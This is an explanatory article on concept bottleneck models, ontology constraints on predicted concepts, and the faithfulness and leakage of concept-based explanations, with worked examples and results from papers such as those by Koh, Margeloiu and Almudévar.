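# Concept bottleneck models and logical constraints on learned concepts

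## Concepts, ontology axioms and three tests for an explanation

A neural network that classifies pictures computes its answer using millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from those weights why it gave a particular answer. One response is concept-based explanation, in which researchers have the network also output human-named properties of the input, such as "has webbed feet" or "has a hooked beak", and present them to the user as the reasons for its answer. A concept is a human-named property or class that a model predicts, either on the way to its final answer or as the answer itself. The best-known design is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), in which one part predicts concepts from the input and a second part predicts the label from those predictions.

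Concepts are also related to one another. For example, no bird is a fish, and every waterbird is a bird. Nothing in a network with a separate output for each concept enforces these relations, so it can give high scores to both Bird and Fish for the same picture. Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI, the field that combines neural networks with logical rules, therefore write such relations down in an ontology, a formal vocabulary of concepts with axioms stating how they relate. They then train or construct the network so that its concept predictions satisfy the axioms. The predictions can look like a better explanation because they no longer contradict each other, but they may still have little to do with how the network reached its answer.

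### How a network outputs concepts

The layer that predicts concepts produces one raw score z per concept, which can take any value. When several concepts can hold at once, designers usually pass each score through the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a raw score of 2 becomes 0.88. Users can then read the result as the probability that the concept holds, and treat anything above 0.5 as a yes.

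Each concept has its own sigmoid, so a high score for Bird does not lower the score for Fish. Suppose the raw scores for one picture are 2 for Bird and 1 for Fish. The sigmoids give 0.88 and 0.73, so the network predicts both. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses this arrangement in its running example and treats the concepts as independent given the picture. Under that assumption, the probability of Bird and Fish together is the product of the two sigmoid outputs, about 0.64, so the network assigns most of the probability to a combination that no animal can have.

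Models usually score concepts that exclude one another with the softmax function, which divides e^z for each concept by the sum of e^z over the whole group. The scores then add up to 1, so at most one can exceed 0.5. The same raw scores of 2 and 1 now give 0.73 for Bird and 0.27 for Fish. However, softmax always distributes the full probability over the group, so a picture of a horse would count as some mixture of bird and fish unless the designer adds a third option, "neither". A single softmax group also can't express that every waterbird is a bird, because both concepts must be true of a waterbird.

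### Three kinds of axiom and one small ontology

Ontologists commonly write axioms in a description logic. Description logics are a family of formal languages that also underlies OWL, the World Wide Web Consortium's ontology language. In *Description Logics*, Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks explain that a concept in these languages stands for a set of individuals, and an axiom is a condition that the sets must meet.

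A subsumption axiom states that every instance of one concept is also an instance of another. For example, Mother ⊑ Parent means that the set of mothers lies inside the set of parents. A definition axiom makes a concept equivalent to a combination of others. For example, Mother ≡ Female ⊓ Parent, where ⊓ is intersection ("and"), means that every mother is a female parent and every female parent is a mother. A disjointness axiom states that two concepts have no instances in common. *A Knowledge Engineering Primer* (2023) gives the example Herbivore ⊓ Carnivore ⊑ ⊥, where ⊥ is the concept with no instances.

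Disjointness is easy to leave out because people take it for granted, but two classes can share members unless an axiom declares that they cannot. *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari, 2026) gives an example in which a program reads musicians' biographies and wrongly extracts the claim that Dischord Records, a record label, influenced the band The Smiths. The ontology allows only artists to influence anyone, so it follows that Dischord Records is an artist. This contradicts its being a label only because the ontology also contains the axiom Artist ⊑ ¬Label ("no artist is a label"), which declares the two classes disjoint.

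A smaller ontology is enough to show what axioms do to a network's outputs. It has four concepts (Bird, Fish, Swims and Waterbird) and two axioms:

- Waterbird ≡ Bird ⊓ Swims
- Bird ⊓ Fish ⊑ ⊥

Waterbird ⊑ Bird and Waterbird ⊑ Swims both follow from the definition of Waterbird, so neither needs a separate subsumption axiom. Four concepts, each marked yes (1) or no (0), have 2⁴ = 16 possible assignments.

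| Bird | Fish | Swims | Waterbird | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | allowed |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | breaks the definition |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | allowed |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | breaks the definition |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | allowed |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | breaks the definition |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | allowed |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | breaks the definition |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | allowed |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | breaks the definition |
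| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | breaks the definition |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | allowed |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | breaks disjointness |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | breaks both |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | breaks both |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | breaks disjointness |

The definition determines the value of Waterbird from the values of Bird and Swims, which reduces the 16 possible assignments to 8. Disjointness rules out two of those, leaving six. One of the six describes a fish that does not swim. It is allowed because the ontology does not include the axiom Fish ⊑ Swims, which would reduce the count to five.

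Description logics were not made for this kind of checking. Krötzsch and colleagues warn that mistaking axioms for the validity checks of a database is a very common modelling error. If a record lists an animal as a Waterbird but has no entry for Bird, a reasoning program infers that the animal is a bird rather than reporting a fault. A network with an output for every concept, however, gives each concept a value, so the full set of values either satisfies the axioms or breaks them.

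Designers can push a network towards the six allowed assignments with a soft constraint or a hard one. A soft constraint is a rule added to the training loss, the quantity that training reduces. If a network gives independent scores of 0.9 for Bird, 0.2 for Fish, 0.8 for Swims and 0.7 for Waterbird, rounding them to yes or no produces an allowed assignment, but the six allowed assignments together have a probability of only 0.48. A soft constraint penalises the other 0.52 during training, but the trained model may still break the rule. Marconato and colleagues note that even a penalty of zero on the training data might not carry over to new inputs. A hard constraint is built into the output layer, which gives the ten forbidden assignments a probability of zero and rescales the rest, so no prediction can break the rule. This is a drawback when the rule is wrong, and Lazzari and colleagues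 count tolerance of an imprecise ontology as an advantage of soft constraints.

### Why anyone wants a network to respect an ontology

Besides preventing silly outputs, axioms matter because the concepts and relations a system uses to describe its domain affect which conclusions it can easily draw. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) calls this catalogue of concepts and relations an "ontological commitment", a term borrowed from knowledge representation. The word "commitment" reflects that a person or a training process has chosen one catalogue over others. For example, a system that files dogs and cats under "pet" can more easily predict that they will appear near people than one that uses a zoologist's classification.

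A trained network has an ontological commitment whether or not anyone gave it one. In *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) illustrate the danger with frogs, cats, dogs and horses. One hierarchy separates the frogs from the mammals, while another groups the animals by the typical background of their photographs. A network with the second hierarchy may classify ordinary pictures well, but for biologically unsound reasons. Keser and colleagues class this as a Clever Hans effect, named after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner. Lee and colleagues describe a case with social consequences, in which a vision model learned to associate aprons with women.

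Comparing a network's commitment with an ontology written by people can find such faults, even when the correct answers aren't available. A head is part of a person, so if a detector reports a head but no person, an engineer can tell that it has made a mistake somewhere, even without seeing the picture. Lee and colleagues also expect readers to find an explanation easier to follow when it uses concepts and relations that people already have. They see logical constraints as a way to align a model with a user's own criteria, for instance on privacy or safety.

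Most of these arguments, however, concern how the network organises its knowledge internally, while an axiom on the outputs constrains only the labels it assigns. For example, a network can sort animals by background, label the groups Bird and Fish, and still satisfy the axiom that no animal is both, because it never gives the same picture both labels.

### Consistency, grounding and faithfulness

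Distinguishing consistency, grounding and faithfulness helps show what an axiom achieves. Predicted concepts are consistent if together they satisfy the axioms, which can be checked using only the predictions and the ontology. A concept output is grounded if it is true of exactly the things its name describes. Checking this requires facts about the world, in practice pictures that people have annotated with concepts. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model used to reach its prediction. Checking this requires examining the model's workings, or at least experimenting on them.

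Consistency without grounding is cheap. A network that answers no to all four concepts for every picture never breaks an axiom, and it is useless. Less trivially, a network could swap the names, so that its Bird output fires for fish and its Fish output fires for birds. Disjointness still holds, and if the Waterbird output fires whenever the Bird and Swims outputs do, so does the definition, although the "waterbirds" are now swimming fish. The axioms cannot detect the swap because, as Krötzsch and colleagues point out, a name in a description logic has no intrinsic meaning, and everything the logic contains about it comes from the axioms. The table above gives a measure of how weak the check is. If the axioms are true, then for any given picture one assignment is correct and 15 are wrong. The axioms exclude ten of the wrong ones and let five through. (Sometimes wrong meanings satisfy the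 rules and still give correct labels, which makes them harder to notice; the literature calls these reasoning shortcuts.)

If every output is true of exactly the things its name describes, and the axioms are true of those things too, the outputs satisfy the axioms. A violated axiom therefore proves that an output or the axiom itself is wrong, but not which. Suppose the annotators marked Swims only when the animal was swimming in the picture, and the network learned this perfectly. For a duck asleep on a lawn, it outputs yes to Bird, no to Swims and yes to Waterbird. Each output fits its name as the annotators understood it, but together they violate the definition of a waterbird as a bird that swims, because the definition's author meant birds that are able to swim.

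Suppose a final classifier outputs the label "waterbird" whenever its scores for Bird and Swims are both high, but the Swims score responds to blue water in the background. For a sparrow in front of a lake, the explanation cites high scores for Bird and Swims. This explanation is faithful to the computation, because the classifier used those two scores and lowering either would have changed the label. The predicted concepts are also consistent. But the sparrow does not swim, and a reader who takes the name Swims literally will form a false belief about both the bird and the model. An explanation can also be faithful when the predicted concepts contradict each other. If a classifier uses high scores for both Bird and Fish, an explanation that reports this is faithful even though the computation is incoherent.

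An explanation can also be well grounded and consistent but unfaithful. A network might output Bird, Fish, Swims and Waterbird without a mistake, yet take its final label from the colour of the background through a side channel, a path from input to label that bypasses the concepts. An explanation that cites the concepts would then describe the animal correctly but misstate how the network chose the label. A similar problem can arise when researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a concept from the internal activity of a trained network. In *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) relay the objection that the probe may detect only a correlation, and that the network may not use what the probe finds.

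An explanation that sounds right but does not reflect the model's reasoning is especially likely to mislead. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and argue that it should be measured separately from faithfulness. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. Axioms probably improve plausibility more than faithfulness. People are unlikely to believe an explanation that calls an animal both a bird and a fish, and removing the contradiction makes it more convincing without necessarily changing how the model arrived at the label.

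Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that a test of faithfulness should use neither human judgements of an explanation's quality nor correct answers, since a wrong prediction also has a true explanation. Tests that meet this requirement intervene on the model. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies two such tests to concepts in its account of "decision faithfulness". The sufficiency test keeps only the concepts that the explanation ranks highest, and the prediction should not change. The comprehensiveness test removes those concepts, which should damage the predictions more than removing randomly chosen ones. Such tests give results in degrees, which suits Jacovi and Goldberg, who regard a strictly faithful explanation as a "unicorn" and ask for a graded measure.

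Papers in this literature use "faithful" in different senses. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) studies bottlenecks fitted to a finished network and calls the concept-predicting part "faithful" when it recovers the intended concepts, which is grounding. The paper adds that accurate labels do not establish grounding. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the word more broadly. It says a concept-based explanation can fail because the model detects the concepts inaccurately, or because the concept scores carry predictive information beyond what their names describe, which is known as leakage.

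Leakage matters particularly for concept bottleneck models because they appear faithful by construction, as the label depends only on the concept scores. If a score named Swims also encodes the bird's species, the classifier may be using the species, in which case the explanation "it swims" omits what decided the label. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against assuming that any model is faithful because of its design, and hold that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs verification like any other.

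## The first concept bottleneck models, on knee X-rays and birds

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the architecture its name and present form. In 2009, researchers had already recognised faces and animals by predicting human-named properties first and then the label. Networks that predicted the label directly from pixels soon outperformed those systems, and people came to think that predicting concepts first reduced accuracy. Koh and colleagues tested whether this still held for modern networks, and whether a person could improve a model's answers by correcting the concepts it predicted.

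### One model in two parts

A concept bottleneck model computes its prediction as ŷ = f(g(x)). The input x is a list of d numbers, such as the pixels of an image. The concept predictor g turns x into k scores, one per concept, and the label predictor f turns those scores into a label. The scores are called a "bottleneck" because f receives only them, not x. An engineer can convert almost any network into such a model by resizing one of its layers to k units and training each unit to match one concept. The training examples therefore need concept labels c as well as the final label y, but the trained model requires only x.

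Training involves two losses. The label loss L_Y measures how far the predicted label is from the true one. The concept loss L_C does the same for each concept separately and adds up the results. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to predict y from the true concept labels. In use, f then has to work with g's predictions, which it never met in training.
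- Sequential training fits g in the same way, but then fits f to g's predictions, so that f can adjust to the mistakes g tends to make.
- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising L_Y + λL_C, where the designer chooses the weight λ (lambda).

The weight λ controls how much concept accuracy the model may trade for label accuracy. With λ = 1, a change that lowers the label loss by 0.1 reduces the total loss only if it raises the concept loss by less than 0.1. With λ = 0.01, the same change reduces the total loss even if the concept loss rises by almost 10. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer isn't trained to match the concepts, and as λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

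g has a separate sigmoid for each yes-or-no concept. In the sequential and joint versions, however, Koh and colleagues passed the raw scores rather than the probabilities to f, which later complicated the interventions.

### Knees and birds

The first dataset came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), which follows people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at risk of it. It has 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients. The model predicted the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, radiologists' standard measure of how severe the disease looks on an X-ray. Radiologists had recorded most of the concepts only for patients with at least grade 2 in one knee, so the concepts were not enough to tell grade 0 from grade 1. Koh and colleagues therefore merged these two grades, which left a scale from 0 to 3.

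The knee concepts are ten graded findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space at particular places in the knee. Koh and colleagues dropped eight others that were absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays. Radiologists use findings like these to assign the grade, so the task suits a bottleneck unusually well. They also recorded the findings for each X-ray, so two knees with the same grade can have different concept labels.

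The second dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes describing features such as wing colour and beak shape. A single crowdworker without expert knowledge supplied each annotation, and the labels were noisy. For the same species, one worker might tick "red belly" and another "rufous belly". Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows had the label "black wings", every crow received it. They then kept the 112 attributes that held for at least ten species.

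The vote removed the noise but gave every photograph of a species the same 112 values, so the labels describe the species and not the individual photograph. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, point out that a picture of a bird from behind may still carry the label "striped breast". Koh and colleagues acknowledge exceptions of this kind, as well as species in which males and females, or adults and young, look different. A network can match such labels perfectly by recognising the species from any visible cue and outputting that species' list. A low concept error is therefore weaker evidence of grounding on CUB than on the knee X-rays.

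### Accuracy against an ordinary network

Koh and colleagues trained an ordinary network for each task as a comparison. These networks had no concept outputs, so the researchers fitted linear probes to their internal activity to measure how well the probes could recover the concepts.

| Model | Knee grade error | Bird species error | Knee concept error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
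| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 (probe) | 9.3% (probe) |

The knee errors are root mean square errors, roughly the typical distance between prediction and truth. The grade error is measured in steps on the four-level scale. The concept errors are measured in standard deviations, so a model that always predicted the average value would have an error of about 1.

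On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not make predictions worse, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On the bird task, Koh and colleagues call the results comparable, which is fair for the joint model, but the independent and sequential models made over a third more mistakes than the ordinary network.

A simplified calculation suggests why a bottleneck can help. Koh and colleagues assume that the concepts are a linear function of the input plus noise of variance σ_C², and that the label is a linear function of the concepts plus noise of variance σ_Y². They then compare the excess error of the two models, meaning the error beyond what the best possible predictor would make. With unlimited data, the excess error of the independent bottleneck, divided by that of a model without concepts, is at most

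((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

If there are 100 input numbers for every concept, and the label is nine times as noisy as the concepts, the ratio is at most (0.01 × 9 + 1)/(9 + 1), or about 0.11. Concepts help most when there are few of them and annotators can judge them more reliably than the label. Real images do not follow a linear formula, so this explains a tendency but does not predict the knee results.

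Koh and colleagues report that a CUB bird attribute has on average about one "yes" label for every nine "no" labels, so a model that always answered "no" would be wrong only about 10% of the time. The probe's 9.3% concept error is barely better than that. The F1 score separates the models better because it gives no credit for correct "no" answers, and it was 0.92 for the bottleneck and 0.77 for the probe.

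Koh and colleagues also tested whether the models relied on backgrounds. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of scene for training, then shuffled the scenes for testing. The ordinary network's error rose to 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent bottleneck models. Several species share each concept, so a concept appears against many backgrounds and the network is less likely to associate it with any one of them. The bottleneck models' accuracy still fell sharply, and Koh and colleagues do not expect every set of concepts to reduce reliance on backgrounds.

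### Correcting a concept by hand

The bottleneck also allows interventions, in which a user replaces a predicted concept value and recomputes the label. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can set the bone spur concept to zero and see what grade the model then gives.

A small invented model shows the arithmetic. It distinguishes great egrets, which have yellow bills, from snowy egrets, which have black bills and yellow feet. Its label predictor adds up weighted concept probabilities:

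- great egret score = 3 × (yellow bill) − 1 × (black bill)
- snowy egret score = −1 × (yellow bill) + 3 × (black bill) + 1 × (yellow feet)

For a photograph of a great egret with its bill in shadow, the concept predictor gives 0.7 for yellow bill, 0.9 for black bill and 0.1 for yellow feet. The great egret scores 2.1 − 0.9 = 1.2 and the snowy egret scores −0.7 + 2.7 + 0.1 = 2.1. A softmax over the two scores gives the snowy egret a probability of 0.71, so the model misclassifies the bird. A user who can see that the bill is yellow sets yellow bill to 1 and black bill to 0. The scores become 3 and −0.9, and the probability of a great egret rises to 0.98.

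Koh and colleagues used an oracle, a program that looks up the annotated value of a concept, in place of a human user. On the knee X-rays, they replaced concepts in a fixed order, beginning with the one that had helped most when corrected on separate validation data. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model had the lowest error of the three, although its error had been slightly higher than the others' before any correction. This fits its training, since its label predictor had learned from true concept values and now received them.

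Interventions did not always help. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with λ = 0.01, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error, because the label predictor had learned to use scores that did not match the concepts well. For reasons they could not explain, a linear label predictor also benefited less from corrections than the small three-layer network they normally used for knee X-rays, even though both had similar errors beforehand.

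The label predictor of the sequential and joint bird models takes raw scores, and a sigmoid reaches exactly 1 only when the raw score is infinite. Koh and colleagues therefore corrected a concept by setting its raw score to the 95th percentile of the training data for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no". They corrected related concepts together, so one answer about wing colour set every wing-colour concept. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several groups of corrections, partly because they chose the groups at random. A joint model that passed probabilities to the label predictor responded better to corrections, but its error without corrections was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the joint model with raw scores.

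These results are optimistic, as Koh and colleagues say about the bird results, because the oracle never misjudges a concept and its answers are based on the assumption that all birds of a species look alike. Bogani and colleagues replaced the oracle with people. In two studies with 705 participants, some received no help, some saw only the model's label, some saw the label and the model's six concepts, and some could also change those concepts. The model was right on 80% of the items that participants saw.

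One study asked participants to tell two species of sparrow apart. Unaided participants were right 73% of the time, those who saw only the model's label 79%, and those who could change concepts 83%. The last two figures did not differ significantly. About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did so. Excluding them raised the figure to 86%, which was significantly better than the label alone, but the people who chose to change concepts may have been more motivated. Participants corrected 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and changed only 5% of the right ones.

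In the other study, the task was to spot fraudulent emails using vaguer concepts such as "time pressure", and changing concepts did not improve accuracy. The sparrow study also had better concept labels than CUB normally provides, because Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which every concept was visible and checked the labels by hand. Their results therefore support interventions where people can easily verify the concepts, but provide little evidence about a model with 112 concepts whose labels may not match the picture.

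An intervention changes only a number in the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may be a good sign of arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling score can make the predicted grade more accurate, but this does not mean that reducing the swelling would improve the knee.

### Two bill colours at once

The egret model gave a yellow bill a probability of 0.7 and a black bill a probability of 0.9. If the names refer to the colour of the whole bill, they cannot both be true, but nothing in a concept bottleneck model detects the conflict. The separate sigmoids allow it, as they did for Bird and Fish, and the concept loss also treats each concept separately. The label predictor multiplies both values by their weights and adds the results.

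A correction can even leave the contradiction in place. If the user sets yellow bill to 1 but forgets to change black bill, the scores become 2.1 and 1.8, and the model correctly predicts the great egret with a probability of 0.57. Its explanation, however, still lists a black bill at 0.9. Koh and colleagues avoided this in their bird experiment by correcting all the colours of a body part together. They grouped the colours only when intervening, so the model can still predict two colours for any part that nobody corrects.

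Average concept error is hardly affected by such cases. If a model gets 111 of 112 concepts right and its one mistake is an extra bill colour, its concept error is 0.9%, the same as for a harmless mistake elsewhere. Better training makes contradictions rarer, since a model that predicted every concept correctly would produce none if the labels were consistent. To rule them out, a designer has to state which concepts exclude each other, for example with the disjointness axiom YellowBill ⊓ BlackBill ⊑ ⊥. The designer also has to decide whether the axiom is true, because some birds have bills of two colours.

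The missing check is for consistency. Faithfulness depends on which step of the model an explanation describes. An explanation of the step from concept scores to label is faithful by construction, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If the label predictor is linear, a user can also see how much each concept contributed. In the uncorrected egret example, the black bill added 2.7 to the snowy egret's score, more than any other concept. The label predictor for the knees is a small multilayer network, so its weights are harder to interpret, but a user can still change a concept and observe the effect.

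The step from image to concepts has no such guarantee, because it runs through a deep network as opaque as the one the bottleneck was meant to replace. The explanation "snowy egret, because of the black bill" does not show whether the network based its score of 0.9 for "black bill" on the bill, the shadow or the background. The step from concepts to label is faithful only to the concept scores, and the names of those scores can still mislead because of leakage. Researchers have developed separate tests for leakage.

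### Concept labels from foundation models

Koh and colleagues describe the need for concept labels as a drawback of their models. Bortolotti, Morettin and colleagues (2025) note in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* that because these labels are expensive, researchers have turned to labels from foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data for many purposes. Designers first need a list of concepts. The survey by Lee and colleagues describes three early sources: ConceptNet (a database of general knowledge), a list of 20,000 common English words, and the language model GPT-3. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, then labels the images.

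The two common ways to do the labelling don't require a person to annotate images. One uses CLIP, a model that converts images and text into vectors in the same space, and takes the similarity between a picture and a phrase such as "yellow bill" as the concept score. The other uses a detector such as Grounding DINO, which searches the picture for the described thing and outputs yes or no.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels with human ones on three datasets. It measured precision, the share of assigned labels that are correct, and recall, the share of correct labels that the model finds. Grounding DINO reached a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90 on CUB, but only 0.56 and 0.54 on photographs of celebrities' faces. On computer-generated scenes of simple coloured objects, its precision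 was 0.18. Debole and colleagues suspect that these scenes differed too much from the model's training pictures, since those must have included plenty of colours and shapes.

Poor concept labels often left the final predictions intact. On the computer-generated scenes, a bottleneck with CLIP's labels reached an F1 score of 0.96 for the final label, close to the 0.99 of a model with human concept labels. Its concept score was 0.31 against 0.99, on a measure of how well each output ranks pictures with the concept above pictures without it. (Random ranking normally scores 0.5 on this measure, so the absolute value is odd, but the gap is very wide.)

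The type of labelling error matters more than the number of errors. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* reports an experiment with artificial images whose true concepts were known. A model trained with 25% of the true labels randomly corrupted still predicted 98% of the concepts correctly, while one trained on CLIP's labels predicted 56% correctly. Random errors are unrelated to the image's content, so they largely cancel out during training. But a labelling model that marks "boat" whenever it detects water repeats the same mistake, so the bottleneck learns it.

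Accuracy on the final label was at least 99% in both cases, because the label predictor had learned to compensate for errors in the concepts. The researchers showed this by replacing the predictor with the correct rule for deriving the class from the concepts. Accuracy stayed at 98% with the random errors but dropped to 54% with CLIP's labels and 4% with Grounding DINO's, where guessing would give about 3%. These images were again unlike the photographs such models are trained on, so the drop may be smaller on other images.

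Some of these newer bottlenecks hardly depend on their concepts. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) examined designs in which a fixed network turns the image into a vector v, a linear layer W_c turns v into concept scores, and a second linear layer W_f turns the scores into a label. The two layers together are equivalent to a single linear layer, W = W_f W_c. If there are enough concept outputs, the second layer can undo the first, whatever the concepts are called. Such models exceeded 85% accuracy on a set of 100 image classes even when the "concepts" were random strings of letters. Tapli and colleagues propose preventing the two layers from merging by adding a nonlinear step to the concept predictor, which was already nonlinear in Koh and colleagues' models.

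A small number of human labels can restore much of the lost accuracy. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) have experts annotate a few images. A Gaussian process, which estimates a value at a new point from known values nearby, then uses the vectors that a vision-language model assigns to the images to extend those annotations to the rest. With only 1% of the data annotated, the concepts were more accurate than those of bottlenecks that relied on the vision-language model alone. The method also treats colour as one concept with several possible values and scores them with a softmax, so it can't predict two colours for the same object.

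## What concept scores carry beyond their names

A concept bottleneck model can predict every concept correctly and still base its label on information that isn't part of any concept. The label predictor usually receives a number for each concept, such as 0.8, rather than the yes or no that the concept's name suggests. The exact value can carry extra information, which is the simplest form of leakage.

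### How one score can separate three garments

Suppose a model sorts pictures of clothes into T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, and its only concept is "top", which is true of all three. Knowing that a garment is a top doesn't help to tell the three apart. If they are equally common, the model should be right only a third of the time. But suppose the concept predictor gives every T-shirt a score of 0.6, every pullover 0.8 and every shirt 0.99. All three scores are above 0.5, so the model's concept accuracy is 100%, and a simple label predictor can now separate the garments:

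- T-shirt score = 0
- pullover score = 10 × (top) − 7
- shirt score = 20 × (top) − 16

When "top" is 0.6, the scores for T-shirt, pullover and shirt are 0, −1 and −4, so the model predicts "T-shirt". At 0.8 they are 0, 1 and 0, and it predicts "pullover". At 0.99 they are 0, 2.9 and 3.8, and it predicts "shirt".

Joint training favors this arrangement. With the usual logarithmic loss, a score of s for a concept that holds gives a loss of −ln(s). If every garment scored 0.99, the concept loss would be only 0.01, but the label loss could not fall below ln 3, or about 1.10. Spreading the scores out raises the average concept loss to 0.25 and lowers the label loss to 0.41. The total falls from 1.11 to 0.66 even when the two losses have equal weight. If the concept loss has a weight of 0.01, spreading the scores barely raises its contribution to the total.

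The explanation "shirt, because it is a top" then leaves out what decided the label. Leakage can also make a correct intervention harmful. A user looking at a T-shirt might notice that "top" is only 0.6 and set it to 1, because the garment is certainly a top. The scores become 0, 3 and 4, and the model changes its correct answer to "shirt".

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) distinguish leakage about the label, as in this example, from interconcept leakage, in which one concept's score carries information about another concept. They note that interconcept leakage can help a model correct its mistakes, because a poorly detected concept can be partly recovered from the scores of the others.

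### The first tests of the bottleneck

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee X-ray models with a bottleneck of only one concept, repeating this for each of the ten concepts. For comparison, they gave a label predictor the true value of the same concept. A model that used only the named concept should do about as badly as this predictor.

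With a single concept, the jointly trained model predicted the arthritis grade with an error between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the predictor that received the concept's true value. Using all ten concepts lowered the jointly trained model's error only to 0.42. Models whose concept predictor had been trained without the label had errors much closer to those of the predictor that received the true value. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only method that delivers the benefits claimed for these models.

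They also made saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence an output, for models trained on the CUB bird photographs. The maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and those for "leg color" did not pick out the leg. This happened with both joint and independent training, so keeping the label out of the concept predictor's training did not ensure that each concept score depended on the right part of the picture. The maps are weaker evidence than the one-concept test, since Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks.

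In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used the concepts "4" and "5" to predict whether a digit was odd or even, in a dataset that contained no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were always absent, so their true values gave no information about the label. Yet the concept scores predicted the label better than yes-or-no values did. The scores may reflect resemblances between digits, such as a 9 looking more like a 4 than a 0 does.

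Mahinpei and colleagues suggest checking the choice of concepts by comparing how well a model does with scores and with yes-or-no values. If it does better with scores, its designers may have chosen concepts that don't suit the task. They also examined concept whitening, a method that encourages the scores for different concepts to be uncorrelated. It did not fully prevent leakage, because one score could still encode several concepts.

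### Penalties and measures for leakage

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that training requires each score to contain enough information to recover its concept, but does not require it to contain only that information. In the worst case, a score could encode the entire picture and still meet the requirement.

Their alternative, the Minimal CBM, penalizes the conditional mutual information I(Z; X | C), which is the information the score Z carries about the input X once the true concept value C is known. In the garment example, someone who already knows the picture shows a top can still learn from the score which of three garments it is, which is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of information. The conditional mutual information is zero only if the scores for all tops follow the same distribution.

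This quantity is impractical to compute directly, so Almudévar and colleagues penalise the squared distance between each raw score and a target that depends only on the true concept. The target is 3 for yes and −3 for no. The garment scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.99 correspond to raw scores of about 0.4, 1.4 and 4.6, and the penalty pulls all three towards 3. The model also adds random noise to the raw scores, which blurs small remaining differences.

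To measure leakage, they left some properties of the images out of the concept list, then calculated how much the scores reduced uncertainty about those properties beyond what the true concepts already did. The table compares an ordinary CBM with a Minimal CBM under the strongest penalty they tried. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images generated from known properties, CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, and AwA2 contains photographs of animals.

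| Dataset | Leakage, CBM | Leakage, Minimal CBM | Label accuracy, CBM | Label accuracy, Minimal CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On MPI3D and Shapes3D, the label was an object's shape, and the concepts described other properties of the scene. The ordinary CBM still identified the shape almost every time. The strongest penalty removed most of this ability, while both models predicted the concepts perfectly. But on CIFAR-10 the same penalty had little effect on leakage, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is still hard to remove completely on highly varied images.

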